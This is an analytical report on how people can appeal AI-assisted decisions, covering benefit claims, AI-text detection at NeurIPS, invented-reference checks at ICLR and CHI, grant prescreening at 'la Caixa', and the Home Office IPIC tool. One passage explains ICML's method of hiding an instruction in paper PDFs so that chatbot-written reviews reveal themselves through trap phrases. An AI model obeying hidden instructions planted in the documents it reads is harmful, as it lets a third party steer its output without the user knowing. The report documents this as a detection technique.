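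Chatbots can help many people appeal. DoNotPay, an older, rule-based chatbot, asked drivers a series of questions and produced a letter contesting a parking ticket. In 2016 its founder said that it had won 160,000 of 250,000 cases in London and New York. That is the company's own count, and American regulators later acted against it for claiming, without testing, that its service could replace a lawyer. Parking tickets are also simpler than disability claims, because a few standard defences cover many of them.

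An appeal letter that a language model writes in a minute can take a reviewer hours to answer. The model may list eleven grounds of appeal when only one has merit, and the reviewer has to read them all to find it. Courts have already had to deal with filings in which a language model invented the precedents. In the staffing example, if half of those affected appealed and the longer letters raised the time per case from three hours to four, the office would need more than thirteen posts. A well-written letter would also be weaker evidence than it used to be that the appellant took the case seriously.

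A form could limit this without making appeals harder. Claimants would state which fact or step was wrong, which document shows it, and what the outcome should have been, and could add anything else they wanted. The claimant would name and attach the second doctor's letter, and a reviewer could check it in minutes, whether a person or an AI had written the rest of the appeal.

Offices will probably also use AI to read appeals. Caputo is optimistic about this kind of use and argues that AI could let courts and the public question large administrative records at much lower cost. An appeal reviewer could ask a model to find every mention of the painkillers in a long file, and the reviewer could then read those pages. Letting the model rank the appeals or propose which to reject is riskier, because the appellant would then face a second AI recommendation while disputing the first. Health Care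 Uncovered reports that patent filings by subsidiaries of UnitedHealth Group describe software that would request authorizations, approve or deny them, appeal the denials and review the appeals. It adds that patents do not show that anyone uses the software.

If letters that are easy to produce do lead many more people to appeal, overturn rates will at least become more informative. Suppose that 50 of 100 refused applicants appeal instead of 12, and the reviewer correctly overturns 20 refusals. The overturn rate falls from 83% to 40%, which an office might present as an improvement. But the 50 appeals show that between 20% and 70% of all the refusals were wrong, whereas the 12 appeals showed only that the share was between 10% and 98%.

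## How research conferences handle appeals against AI-based screening

Conferences choose what appeal, if any, to offer a rejected author, and they have to decide on thousands of papers by a fixed date, mostly with unpaid labour. In 2026, several of the largest computer science conferences used automated tools to screen papers or their reviewers. An author's chances of rebutting an accusation depended heavily on the kind of evidence. It is simpler to show that a reference is real, by sending the cited document, than to show that AI did not write the paper.

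### The NeurIPS position paper track

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view. For 2026, the track's policy required people to write the final paper themselves and allowed AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors also had to declare how they had used AI. The chairs then ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. NeurIPS (2026) published the results in a blog post, *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*.

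Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those with a probability above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A score of 100% therefore means Pangram found signs of AI throughout the paper, not that AI wrote every sentence. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%.

A few AI-written sentences might be enough to flag a long window, so the chairs repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The shorter windows also missed more AI writing. Ten papers written by ChatGPT all scored 100% with the long windows, but only seven reached 90% with the shorter ones. The chairs accepted this loss to reduce the risk of false accusations.

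They also took a 100-word passage from each of ten papers presented in 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, before ChatGPT existed. A language model then edited, rewrote or replaced the passages in a dozen ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses, while it did flag the clearly forbidden ones. The chairs then set these thresholds:

| Pangram score | Other evidence | Papers | Outcome |
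|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.9 | None | 77 | Desk rejection, no ordinary appeal |
| At least 0.8 | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this threshold, or had another desk rejection | 79 | Desk rejection, no ordinary appeal |
| At least 0.5 | The author declared no AI use or made no declaration | 22 | Desk rejection, no ordinary appeal |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | None | 123 | Desk rejection unless the authors showed that they had complied |

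The 178 papers without an ordinary appeal made up 18.4% of submissions. The thresholds were lenient in one respect, because about 600 papers scored at least 0.5 with the shorter windows, but the chairs acted against only 301.

The published figures don't clearly agree. The text gives 969 submissions and one table gives 971, a trivial difference. A bigger problem is that the 12.7% of submissions reported to score at least 0.9 would be about 123 papers, but the decision table puts 77 in that range and 123 between 0.8 and 0.9. Perhaps 46 of the 79 papers in the second row also scored above 0.9, since that row has no upper limit, and the repeated 123 is a coincidence. But if the chairs put a number in the wrong row, it is unclear how many authors were in the range that allowed an appeal. The chairs could settle this by publishing the scores without names.

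### What the authors had to prove

The 123 authors had until 15 June 2026 to send evidence. They had to link to an online copy of the paper with its version history, and identify one version from before they used AI, one from just after the AI's most substantial edits, and the one they submitted. They then had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its work. The chairs were willing to consider equivalent evidence. The track's own team, which had flagged the papers, would also judge the replies. If an appeal succeeded, the paper would not be desk rejected.

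The chairs gave two main reasons for putting the burden on authors. People who use AI heavily but responsibly are often indistinguishable from people who break the rules, and the chairs thought it wrong to make the research community do the work of telling them apart. They also argued that an author who submits AI-generated text shifts the work of verifying it to the peer reviewers. Authors who want to use AI extensively should therefore document how they use it.

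Asking authors for drafts is reasonable, because only they have them. But the policy, as the chairs quote it, required authors to declare their AI use and did not require them to keep a version history. A researcher who works offline and saves over the same file could have obeyed every rule and still have no earlier drafts to send. The chairs expect such records to become the default in future years, and the demand would be fairer if authors knew about it before they started writing.

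Some honest authors would also have struggled to provide the required evidence. A person who used no AI would have no version from just after the AI's edits, and would have to hope that the chairs accepted an ordinary version history instead. The test for an appeal also didn't quite match the policy. An author could write a complete draft and have AI rephrase every sentence without changing the argument. This would go well beyond copy-editing, but the author could still show that the AI had added no substance. It is unclear whether such an appeal should have succeeded.

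Other procedures put more of the burden on the accuser. A rule linked to ACL Rolling Review, a shared peer review system in language research, lets authors present evidence if they suspect that AI wrote a review of their paper. The programme chairs act only where there is "no reasonable doubt", according to CSPaper's *peer review in computer science good bad broken*, which reproduces the rule. The accused reviewer can then appeal to an ethics committee. *High-impact AI in editorial review and decision making*, a guide for journal editors, advises them to phrase a suspicion as a request for clarification or evidence. NeurIPS did roughly this for the 123 authors, though under threat of rejection, but not for the 178.

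The chairs said those 178 rejections could not be appealed "under standard circumstances", but did not say what would count as an exception. In 2025, when the track was new, its organisers checked every desk rejection in two independent passes. NeurIPS said at the time that they were also considering a public appeals process because the criteria for position papers are unusually subjective. The track received nearly 700 initial submissions that year and 969 in 2026.

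As of early December 2026, NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many of the 123 authors sent evidence or how many kept their papers in the competition. Without those figures, nobody outside the track can tell how often its appeal reviewers changed their minds.

### How many rejections could have been wrong

If people had written all 969 papers without AI, the number that Pangram wrongly flagged would depend on its false positive rate, the share of human-written papers that it treats as AI-written:

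| False positive rate | Expected number of wrongly flagged papers |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 5% | 48 |

The estimate for each rate is high because AI did write some of the papers. Even 48 errors would leave more than 250 of the 301 flagged papers unexplained, so the chairs were almost certainly right that many authors had used AI heavily.

The chairs cited audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%. They also ran it on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, and none reached 50%. That is encouraging, but finding no errors in 159 papers is still compatible with a true rate of almost 2%, or about 18 of 969 papers. The published results for those 159 papers also come from the long windows, while the chairs chose shorter ones for the NeurIPS papers.

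Critics said Pangram had not been validated enough. According to *NeurIPS 2026 Used an AI Detector to Reject Papers Without Validating It*, the researcher S. Berezin complained that nobody had tested Pangram on the style of academic machine learning papers before NeurIPS used it to reject them. The FAccT test partly answers this, since the chairs picked FAccT because its papers resemble many position papers. But they used only ten passages to test how Pangram handled permitted editing, and a researcher who writes in a second language may rely on such editing much more than the people who wrote those passages did.

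One rejected researcher, probably Berezin, also ran Pangram on papers by the track chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%, according to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*. The other account attributes the 69% to a rejected paper. Those scores do not show that Pangram was wrong, because the chairs may have used AI. The researcher accepted that a score does not settle authorship. Under their thresholds, the chairs would reject a paper that scored 69% only if its author had denied using AI or declared nothing.

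The chairs also used an author's other desk rejection to support a score of 0.8, although the same error might have caused both rejections. If Pangram misclassifies a person's style as AI, it will probably do so in more than one of their papers. The chairs would then treat one high score as support for the other and refuse an appeal to someone who especially needed it.

Detecting AI text correctly may still not identify the papers a conference wants to exclude. Jessica, in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a statistics blog, imagines three types of author:

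- Type A has the ideas and does much of the writing.
- Type B leaves much of both the thinking and the writing to AI.
- Type C has the ideas but gets AI to write them up.

A good detector flags almost every paper by types B and C and almost none by type A. If 40% of authors are type A, 40% type B and 20% type C, the chance that a flagged paper comes from type B is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or two-thirds. Jessica treats only type B papers as unacceptable and assumes that rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through. Rejecting on the flag alone then makes sense only if the chance of type B is above two-thirds, so her example is exactly on the boundary. If type C rises to 25% and type A falls to 35%, the chance drops to about 62%, which is too low to reject on the flag alone.

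Jessica makes clear that the percentages are guesses, and the NeurIPS policy also prohibited what type C does. Her model is still useful for judging appeals because a version history can often separate types B and C, which the flag cannot do. If a conference cares mainly about who did the thinking, an appeal gives it information that a better detector could not.

### Invented references and hidden phrases

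ICLR, another large AI conference, relied on evidence that authors could dispute more easily. It had promised to desk reject papers where it found "concrete evidence" of undisclosed AI use, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). In practice, this evidence was mostly references to nonexistent publications, which language models sometimes invent. ICLR describes the procedure in *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*.

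At ICLR, software extracted the references from each paper and looked for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. An area chair, who oversees the peer review of a group of papers, therefore checked each flagged reference, and the programme chairs checked it again. At least three people looked at each paper with a flagged reference before ICLR could reject it. Authors could appeal if the organisers had still made a mistake.

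These routine human checks left appeals with a narrow question, whether the cited publication existed, and an author who could produce it would have a case that was almost impossible to refute. ICLR also ran AI-text detectors on its submissions, but it gave the results to area chairs to consider and did not reject papers on the score alone. It desk rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for violations of all kinds. The retrospective does not report how many of these involved invented references, when appeals were due, who decided them or how many succeeded.

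ICML, a third large conference, rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2% of submissions, because an author had broken its rules on using language models in peer review. One of its two policies for peer reviewers banned language models entirely, and the other allowed them for limited purposes, such as understanding a paper. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 506 peer reviewers who had agreed to the ban broke it in 795 reviews. If one of them was the author designated to peer review on behalf of a submission, ICML rejected that submission.

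ICML checked for AI-written reviews by hiding an instruction in each paper's PDF, rather than by using a detector of AI text. The organisers picked two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, and the hidden text was an instruction for language models to include both in their review. A person would not normally see it, but anyone who gave the file to a chatbot and copied its answer would probably submit both phrases. Even if an ordinary review contained fifty phrases from the list, the chance that it included both of the chosen ones would be less than one in ten million. A person also inspected each flagged review, partly to make sure that the reviewer had not simply mentioned the hidden text.

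This is much stronger evidence than a writing-style score, and a peer reviewer could dispute it on specific grounds, such as having worked under the permissive policy. But neither the post nor ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* describes a way to appeal. The programme chairs, the integrity chair or an oversight committee investigates suspected misconduct, and ICML may give other conferences and journals the names of people it finds responsible. Those people have strong reason to want a second review, even if the test is very accurate.

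A doctoral student could lose a submission because a senior co-author pasted somebody else's paper into a chatbot, even if the student knew nothing about it. Rechecking the finding would not help, since it was correct. The student would need to argue that the penalty was unfair, and an appeal limited to factual errors would not allow that.

Hidden instructions can also harm authors whom nobody suspects. NeurIPS used them in 2026 to catch peer reviewers who uploaded papers to chatbots. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) describes how Sören Auer, a computer scientist, found one in a paper and rejected the paper because he thought its authors were trying to manipulate the review. He withdrew his objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about it online. The organisers told peer reviewers who contacted them about the text not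 to penalise the paper, but this did not help papers whose reviewers never contacted them.

### Tools that judge whether a paper is good enough

An author can prove that a reference exists, but it is harder to disprove a judgment that a paper is unoriginal. CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, announced in August 2026 that it would add a stage called assisted desk rejection. In a Mastodon post, Crichton (2026) described it as a plan to reject 40–50% of papers after associate chairs, who each manage the peer review of about fifteen papers, had read AI-generated summaries. At that rate, CHI would have rejected about 2,700 to 3,400 of the 6,730 complete submissions it received the year before. Echtler (2026) publicly asked the organisers to name the model and publish the rubric or prompt.

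Two days later, Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, listed four tools and noted that one, for assisted desk rejection, was not used in CHI 2027. The other three check that a submission is complete, match papers with peer reviewers, and flag possible desk rejections on more basic grounds. Cox, Tang and colleagues stressed that people make every consequential decision, but conceded that having a "human in the loop" is not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

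A copy of CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process* from 5 September still described the fourth tool as in use. The tool would score each paper for originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity. If the score suggested rejection, an associate chair would read the paper and the assessment, and two more senior chairs would have to confirm the rejection. The organisers had probably not updated the page, but an author who relied on it would have believed an AI assessment might have influenced the outcome.

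CHI gives authors the best chance to respond at the completeness check, where the least is at stake. The tool reports problems to them, such as an invalid identification number for a peer reviewer, and they have a short time to fix these before screening begins. They can therefore correct an AI recommendation before it does any damage. For assisted desk rejection, the associate chair gives them written feedback, but the page does not mention an appeal.

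A general appeals procedure may exist. An archived page from SIGCHI, the professional body behind CHI, sets out an order for challenging unfair reviews at conferences that allow it. The author goes first to the associate chair, then to the subcommittee chair, the track chair, the programme chair and finally ACM, SIGCHI's parent organisation. If CHI 2027 followed that order for assisted desk rejections, the first three appeals would go to people in the same roles as those who had approved the rejection, and an author might have to reach the programme chair before anyone new read the paper.

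AAAI, which also runs a large AI conference, tried something less drastic for its 2026 meeting. It gave papers a labelled, purely advisory AI review alongside the human ones. The label removed a common obstacle to appeals, since authors could see the AI recommendation and spot its mistakes. AAAI reviews papers in two phases and normally invites authors to respond only after the first round of rejections. It is unclear whether the pilot let them respond earlier. If it did not, an author rejected in the first phase would have had no opportunity to point out that the AI review had overlooked a key experiment.

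### How journal appeals compare

Journals have long let authors appeal decisions made without AI. An author can usually argue that the editor or a peer reviewer made a factual error, or that the process was flawed, for instance because a reviewer had a conflict of interest. Merely disagreeing with the experts' opinion of the paper is not enough. The editor checks whether the complaint is specific and whether correcting the error could plausibly change the decision. The editor may then explain the decision better, consult another editor or obtain a new review.

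| Procedure | Who is notified, and when | Who must prove what | Deadline | Who decides | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 178 papers | Authors, on rejection | Chairs relied on the score, in some cases with other evidence | No ordinary appeal | No ordinary appeal | No ordinary appeal |
| NeurIPS, 123 papers | Authors, before rejection | Authors must show that they followed the policy | 15 June 2026 | The track's team | The paper avoids desk rejection |
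| ICLR, invented references | Authors, on rejection | Chairs must confirm the error first; authors can then rebut it | Not published | Not published | Not published, presumably reinstatement |
| ICML, banned use of AI by peer reviewers | Authors, on rejection | Organisers must verify each flagged review | No appeal described | No appeal described | No appeal described |
| CHI, completeness check | Authors, before screening | Authors correct the problem | A short window | Not published | The corrected paper goes on to screening |
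| CHI, assisted desk rejection | Authors, with written feedback | Three chairs must agree | No appeal described | No appeal described | No appeal described |
| Journal appeal | Authors, in the decision letter | Authors must identify a factual or procedural error | Varies | An editor | An explanation, another opinion or a new review |

The journal rule works well for invented references at ICLR, because whether a publication exists is a question of fact. Whether AI wrote a paper is also a question of fact, but the author needs drafts to answer it. The rule would exclude most appeals against an AI assessment of originality, allowing only those that identify a checkable mistake. An author could appeal if the tool reported no evidence for a claim and the evidence was in section 5, but not if the tool rated the evidence uninteresting.

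This limit is easier to defend when peer reviewers who know the subject have considered the paper, even if the author disagrees with them. If an associate chair rejects a paper after a quick reading guided by an AI assessment, there may be no expert opinion for the rule to protect. A conference that screens this way could reasonably allow a slightly broader appeal, in which authors may also argue that the chair misunderstood the paper's claims.

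### Volume and fairness

Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. Early-career researchers do much of the work without pay. Funders such as the "la Caixa" Foundation have also used AI to screen grant proposals.

Human reviewers also miss problems. GPTZero, which sells a citation-checking tool, found at least 100 invented citations in 51 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025, after at least three peer reviewers had read each paper (The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*). Cox and colleagues use findings like this to argue that people and automated systems fail in different ways. That is a good reason to let software check references, but a weaker reason to let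 it assess originality, where nobody can look up the right answer.

A large number of submissions is a better reason to screen papers than to refuse appeals, because only rejected authors can appeal. If all 178 NeurIPS authors without an ordinary appeal had sent a version history, and each history had taken half an hour to check, the five chairs and assistant chairs would have needed about eighteen hours each. That is a lot to ask of volunteers, but they had already agreed to consider evidence from 123 others. Whether it would have been worthwhile depends on the false positive rate. If all the wrongly flagged papers in the earlier calculation were among the 178, checking every history would have revealed one mistake at a rate of 0.1%, but mistakes in more than a quarter of the cases at 5%.

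A rejected author can also submit elsewhere, so the harm is usually smaller than losing a government benefit. Screening may help authors by telling them early that a paper has no chance. But rejecting a paper for breaking a rule on AI also accuses its author of misconduct, which calls for a better chance to reply than a rejection for using the wrong template. NeurIPS could have offered this with little extra work by opening appeals only to authors who already had a dated version history, although that would still have excluded honest authors who kept no drafts.

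Conferences can avoid some of these disputes by changing their rules on AI-generated text. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that FAccT banned such text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for the paper. Authors who disclose honestly then have little to fear from a detector, and type C authors no longer have to hide how they work.

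A disclosure rule protects peer reviewers only if someone enforces it. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Munger (2026) writes that within two months, three reputable journals sent him largely AI-generated papers to review. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, and in each case he found the disclosure missing or incomplete. The editors told him they would not act on the problem but he could raise it in his review. No author was wrongly rejected, but Munger still had to do the checking that the NeurIPS chairs had wanted to spare their peer reviewers.

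## Appeals against rankings and priority lists

Someone whose file a model has placed low in a queue may hear nothing for months, so unlike a desk-rejected author, she has no rejection to appeal against. If she complains, the office can truthfully reply that it has not decided her case yet. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a score can count as a decision if the recipient draws strongly on it, but her place in a queue also depends on who else has applied and how many files the staff can handle. The office may also use up its staff time or budget before anyone hears her appeal.

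### What happens when one file moves up

Suppose 100 disability claimants are waiting for a home assessment, and the benefit office's doctors can visit 20 of them this month. A model scores the claims for urgency, and the doctors will visit the top 20. The claimant with the back injury is 35th because the model missed her second doctor's letter. She finds out and appeals, and the office corrects her score, which moves her up to 15th. The twenty people who were between 15th and 34th each drop one place. Nineteen of them are unaffected this month, but the man who was 20th is now 21st and loses his visit. He never learns this, because nobody had told him he was due to have one.

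Correcting a wrong refusal usually takes nothing from other claimants, because an office that pays everyone who qualifies just pays one more person. In the queue, moving one person up moves someone else down. That is fair if the scores are accurate, because the woman's case is then more urgent than the man's, but nobody has checked his score. If his file is also missing a letter and he should have been 12th, the more urgent case has lost a visit because of her appeal. An office that corrects only the files of people who appeal will tend to favour people who are good at appealing.

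The appeal also has to succeed in time. If the doctors have finished their 20 visits, being 15th on last month's list won't get her one. The office can put her first on next month's list, but then someone else loses a visit. And if the correction had moved her only from 35th to 25th, she would not have had a visit even though she was right about the error.

An American court faced this problem in *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), a case that did not involve AI. Barr, a maker of generic drugs, complained that the Food and Drug Administration had missed the legal deadline for deciding its applications. The court agreed but refused to order the agency to act faster, largely because moving Barr to the front would have moved everyone else back. This reasoning is a good reason to refuse someone who only wants to be served sooner, but it is less convincing when someone can show that an error put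 her in the wrong place.

### Four grounds for challenging a rank

A person who thinks her rank is wrong could mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

| Ground | Example from the disability queue | What she needs to see | What changes if she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The model missed a doctor's letter | The record the model used | Her own score |
| Wrong criterion | The model ranks claims by how quickly staff can close them, not by urgency | The factors in the score and the office's rules on priority | Potentially everyone's score |
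| Unequal treatment | People who write in a second language get lower scores for the same condition | Scores for many claimants, by group | The scores of a whole group |
| Wrong cut-off | The doctors have time for 25 visits, but the office stops at 20 | Staffing figures and the reason for the limit | Five more people get a visit, and nobody loses one |

An individual appeal works best against wrong data, because the appellant can prove the error from her own papers. She might also show that a criterion is wrong by comparing the score's factors with the office's published rules. The reviewer must then choose between rescoring only her file, which leaves the other 99 people with scores based on the wrong criterion, and rescoring the whole list, which could mean that several people lose their visits without having had a say.

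Unequal treatment seldom shows up in a single file, so proving it usually takes an audit or a group claim. A cut-off is often a budget decision that an appeal reviewer cannot change. The person appealing can still object that the office broke its own rule in setting the cut-off, or that the scores are too imprecise to separate the 20th file from the 21st.

Even careful human rankings can be unstable. In the 2020 round of a Spanish grant programme, shortlisted proposals moved an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the written peer review and the interviews. Some of that movement reflects what the committees learned in the interviews, but a gap of one place in the written ranking evidently meant little.

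### The "la Caixa" Foundation's screening of grant proposals

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona, which funds health research in Spain and Portugal, runs that programme. The programme gives up to €500,000 to a single organisation or €1 million to a consortium, and about one applicant in twenty succeeds. Funders are under growing pressure to reduce their backlogs of applications. Applications to 12 funders around the world rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026).

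Some funders have tried ranking every application with AI. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system that ranked a whole pool in two days for about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. In a test on more than 200 past applications, it was as good as generalist reviewers at picking the proposals that had won funding, although its shortlist would have been slightly different. The test could not show whether any unfunded proposals would have been better choices.

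The "la Caixa" Foundation's screen picks out the weakest proposals so that the foundation can remove them before peer review. It does not rank the whole pool. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), who work for the foundation and its contractors, describe the system in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. Three language models independently classify each proposal from its scientific text, without personal details about the applicants. The foundation trained the models on past proposals and their peer-review scores, which range from 1 to 8. Each model sorts a new proposal into one of three classes. In 2023, the bottom class represented scores below 5.54 and the top class scores above 6.19.

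If all three models choose the bottom class, two people who have served on earlier selection committees read the proposal. Either of them can send it to full peer review if they have a reasonable doubt. Otherwise the foundation dismisses it. The models only classify text, although Science|Business called the system generative AI.

The foundation tested the system alongside the normal competition in 2022 without acting on its results. It began using the system in 2023. The 2025 figures come from Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

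| Round | Proposals | Flagged by all three models | Sent to peer review by the readers | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 (26%) | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 (36%) | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 (38%) | 76 |

In 2025, 638 proposals went to peer review, and 34 of them won funding. The readers overruled the models in more than a third of flagged cases in both years of real use, so they were not simply approving a list. After the trial, though, they told the foundation that knowing a proposal had been flagged could prejudice them, which is a form of automation bias. The foundation replied that dismissing a good proposal is much worse than sending a poor one to peer review, so readers should not hesitate to overrule the models.

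### What the foundation tells applicants

Applicants get better notice of AI use than most people in a queue ordered by AI. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation* for the 2025 call disclosed that AI flags some applications and that two experts check them. Dismissed applicants receive an email. The rules guarantee an evaluation report only to eligible applicants and do not allow appeals against a dismissal.

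The ban is not specific to AI, since the "la Caixa" Foundation also refuses appeals in its separate HealthCare Research call, which describes no AI check of eligibility. But Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argued in 2024 that the AI screen needed an appeal even though ordinary peer review had none. They wrote that the readers evaluate each proposal only superficially and have an incentive to accept the flag. People who run a system rarely criticise it in this way. The foundation linked to their article in its rules for 2025 but still refused appeals.

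A dismissal now has more serious consequences than in 2025, when it did not prevent anyone from applying again. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Convocatoria 2026* (2025) then announced that the leader and principal investigators of a proposal dismissed for its content could not lead a proposal in the next round. The foundation's *CaixaResearch Health Call* (2026) applies this ban to the 2027 round and announces the same ban for the following round. The content check for 2026 still combined an algorithm with two human evaluators, according to the listings site fundsforNGOs. People whose proposals scored below 5.50 in the 2026 peer review face the same ban, but three or four experts had read those proposals in full.

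It is also unclear what an appellant could base an argument on. The foundation can calculate how the models' assessment changes when it removes a particular section from a proposal. In one example, a proposal did better without its section on ethical and social issues. The applicant would learn from this which section lowered the assessment, but not what was wrong with it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider explanation the system's main limitation.

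An applicant with an unconventional project would have a better argument, on the ground of wrong criterion. The models look for statistical similarities with earlier proposals instead of applying the foundation's evaluation criteria, and the foundation warned its readers that the models might flag good work for being too unusual. Yet the call asks for groundbreaking research and encourages unconventional approaches. It also gives a quarter of the marks to the project leader and team, and the models have no information about them. The two readers are supposed to correct for any bias against unusual work, but they may also prefer familiar projects.

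### How many dismissals were wrong

The 76 proposals dismissed in 2025 never reached peer review, so no one can say how many deserved funding. The best indication comes from the 2022 trial, in which every proposal also went through the normal competition. Of the 86 that the screen would have dismissed, one won a grant. Both readers had agreed with the models that it should be dismissed, and the peer reviewers were divided because some thought its impact would be too local. The readers also rejected another eventual winner, which the models had not flagged and the foundation had included for comparison.

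If the screen made mistakes at the same rate in 2025, about one applicant lost a grant because of it. But one case in 86 is too few for a precise estimate, and the number could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about five. None of the 65 proposals that readers sent back to peer review in 2022 and 2023 won funding, which suggests that the models mostly flag weak proposals. This is weaker evidence about unusual proposals that both the models and the readers underrated.

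Mistakes may also affect later rounds. The foundation retrains the models every year, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect dismissed proposals to count as examples of the bottom class, even though no peer reviewer has scored them. If the screen dismissed a good proposal, the models would then be trained to dismiss similar ones.

The foundation could measure the problem by sending a random sample of the dismissed proposals to full peer review. Reviewing fifteen a year would add at least 45 reviews to the existing 1,900 or so. Because so few proposals win grants, it would take many years to estimate how many of the dismissed ones would have won. But the foundation could soon see whether any of the fifteen scored well enough for the shortlist.

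An appeal would be easier to arrange here than in the disability queue, because reinstating a proposal gives the peer reviewers one more to read but displaces no other proposal at that stage. For the 2027 round, the eligibility check runs through November and December and peer review starts in January, so there could be a short appeal period between them. The foundation could ask a third reader to consider each appealed proposal with a one-page reply from the applicant. At an hour each, 76 appeals would take one person about two weeks. Automatically giving every appeal a full review would defeat the purpose of the screen if most of the applicants it excluded appealed.

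### The Home Office's IPIC tool

In immigration enforcement, a high place on a priority list can harm the person listed. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next case or action for a caseworker to consider. The *Guardian* reported on it in November 2024, after campaigners obtained redacted manuals and impact assessments through freedom of information requests. About 41,000 people were then subject to removal action. The tool used data including ethnicity, health markers and criminal convictions. The department did not specifically tell people that the tool was processing their cases.

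According to that report, an official who accepts a recommendation about returning someone to their home country clicks a button and confirms that other systems are up to date. An official who rejects it must tick boxes for the reasons and write an explanation. Recording why officials disagree can help improve the tool, but asking for reasons only when they disagree makes agreement the quicker choice. The "la Caixa" screen has the opposite default, since a single reader's doubt can overrule three models.

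On 18 August 2025, a campaign group complained to the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* summarises the case against IPIC and a second tool, which the department uses in electronic monitoring. It argues that the Home Office:

- gives people inadequate and contradictory information about how it uses their data;
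- has no clear and accessible legal basis for the processing;
- collects more data than necessary, reuses it for an incompatible purpose and keeps some of it too long;
- has not carried out a lawful data protection impact assessment, and may have carried out none for the second tool;
- provides so little human review that some decisions may be solely automated.

Before the complaint, the Home Office had described IPIC as a "rules-based workflow tool". It said a caseworker reviews every recommendation and has to weigh it on its individual merits. If that description is right, IPIC is evidence about rule-based automation rather than AI that learns from data. The tool would be no less of a problem for the people on the list, but it should be easier to contest, because the department could tell a person which rule had brought her case forward.

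A caseworker can decide whether action is justified in one case, but the person concerned may want to know why the department chose her case before thousands of others. She may be able to appeal the refusal of an asylum or human rights claim, or ask a court to review her removal, but these challenges also concern only whether the department may remove her. If it may, a wrong entry in the tool could have brought her removal forward by a year without giving her an obvious ground of appeal.

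Unequal treatment may be a more promising ground for appeal, at least for a group. Until August 2020, the Home Office used a rule-based "streaming tool" that rated visa applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged it in court with support from the legal group Foxglove, and the Home Office withdrew it before the hearing. A refused applicant could hardly have discovered the unequal treatment from their own file alone.

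As of early December 2026, the ICO does not appear to have published a decision on the IPIC complaint. An earlier Privacy International complaint, about GPS tags for migrants, led to an enforcement notice after about eighteen months. At that pace, a decision on IPIC would come in early 2027. The UK's looser rules on automated decisions came into force after the complaint, but they limit the use of sensitive data, which Privacy International says both tools process.

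### Remedies for people in a queue

Publishing criteria would help people identify a wrong one if the criteria describe what the model does. The "la Caixa" Foundation publishes its marking scheme, including the percentages, but that scheme is for human reviewers. For a model that learns from data, a funder could publish what it trained the model to predict, what information the model uses and what the cut-off is. An applicant could then argue, for example, that similarity to past proposals is a poor test of groundbreaking research.

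People also need to know that their priority is low in time to challenge it. In the disability queue, the office could send 80 letters, each giving the person's expected wait, the documents the model used and a way to correct the record. The exact rank would be less useful, since it changes whenever a new claim arrives. Advance notice is harder to defend for an enforcement list, because some people might hide. The Home Office could still disclose its reasons after acting, so that people could at least check them for wrong data.

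A maximum waiting time protects people even if they never find out their rank. If 20 new claims arrive each month and all of them rank above the remaining 80, those 80 will never get a visit. Setting aside five of the 20 monthly visits for the oldest claims would reach all 80 within 16 months, and setting aside ten would do so within eight, but more urgent cases would wait longer. Even if the doctors visited nobody else, the 80 visits would take four months, so the office could not promise a shorter wait without hiring more doctors.

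A waiting limit does not help when the money runs out each round. For a grant applicant, the closest equivalent to a limit is the chance to apply again next year, which the "la Caixa" Foundation has taken away from applicants it dismisses.

Reserving places prevents capacity from running out before an appeal. The office could schedule 18 visits immediately and keep two for successful appellants. If nobody succeeded, the people ranked 19th and 20th would get those visits, but later than they otherwise would have. If three people succeeded, one would wait until the next month. The "la Caixa" Foundation already keeps a reserve list of the next two projects in each of its five research areas, which it can fund if money is left over or a winner withdraws. A similar list could include successful appellants, but they would depend on spare money unless the funder set some aside.

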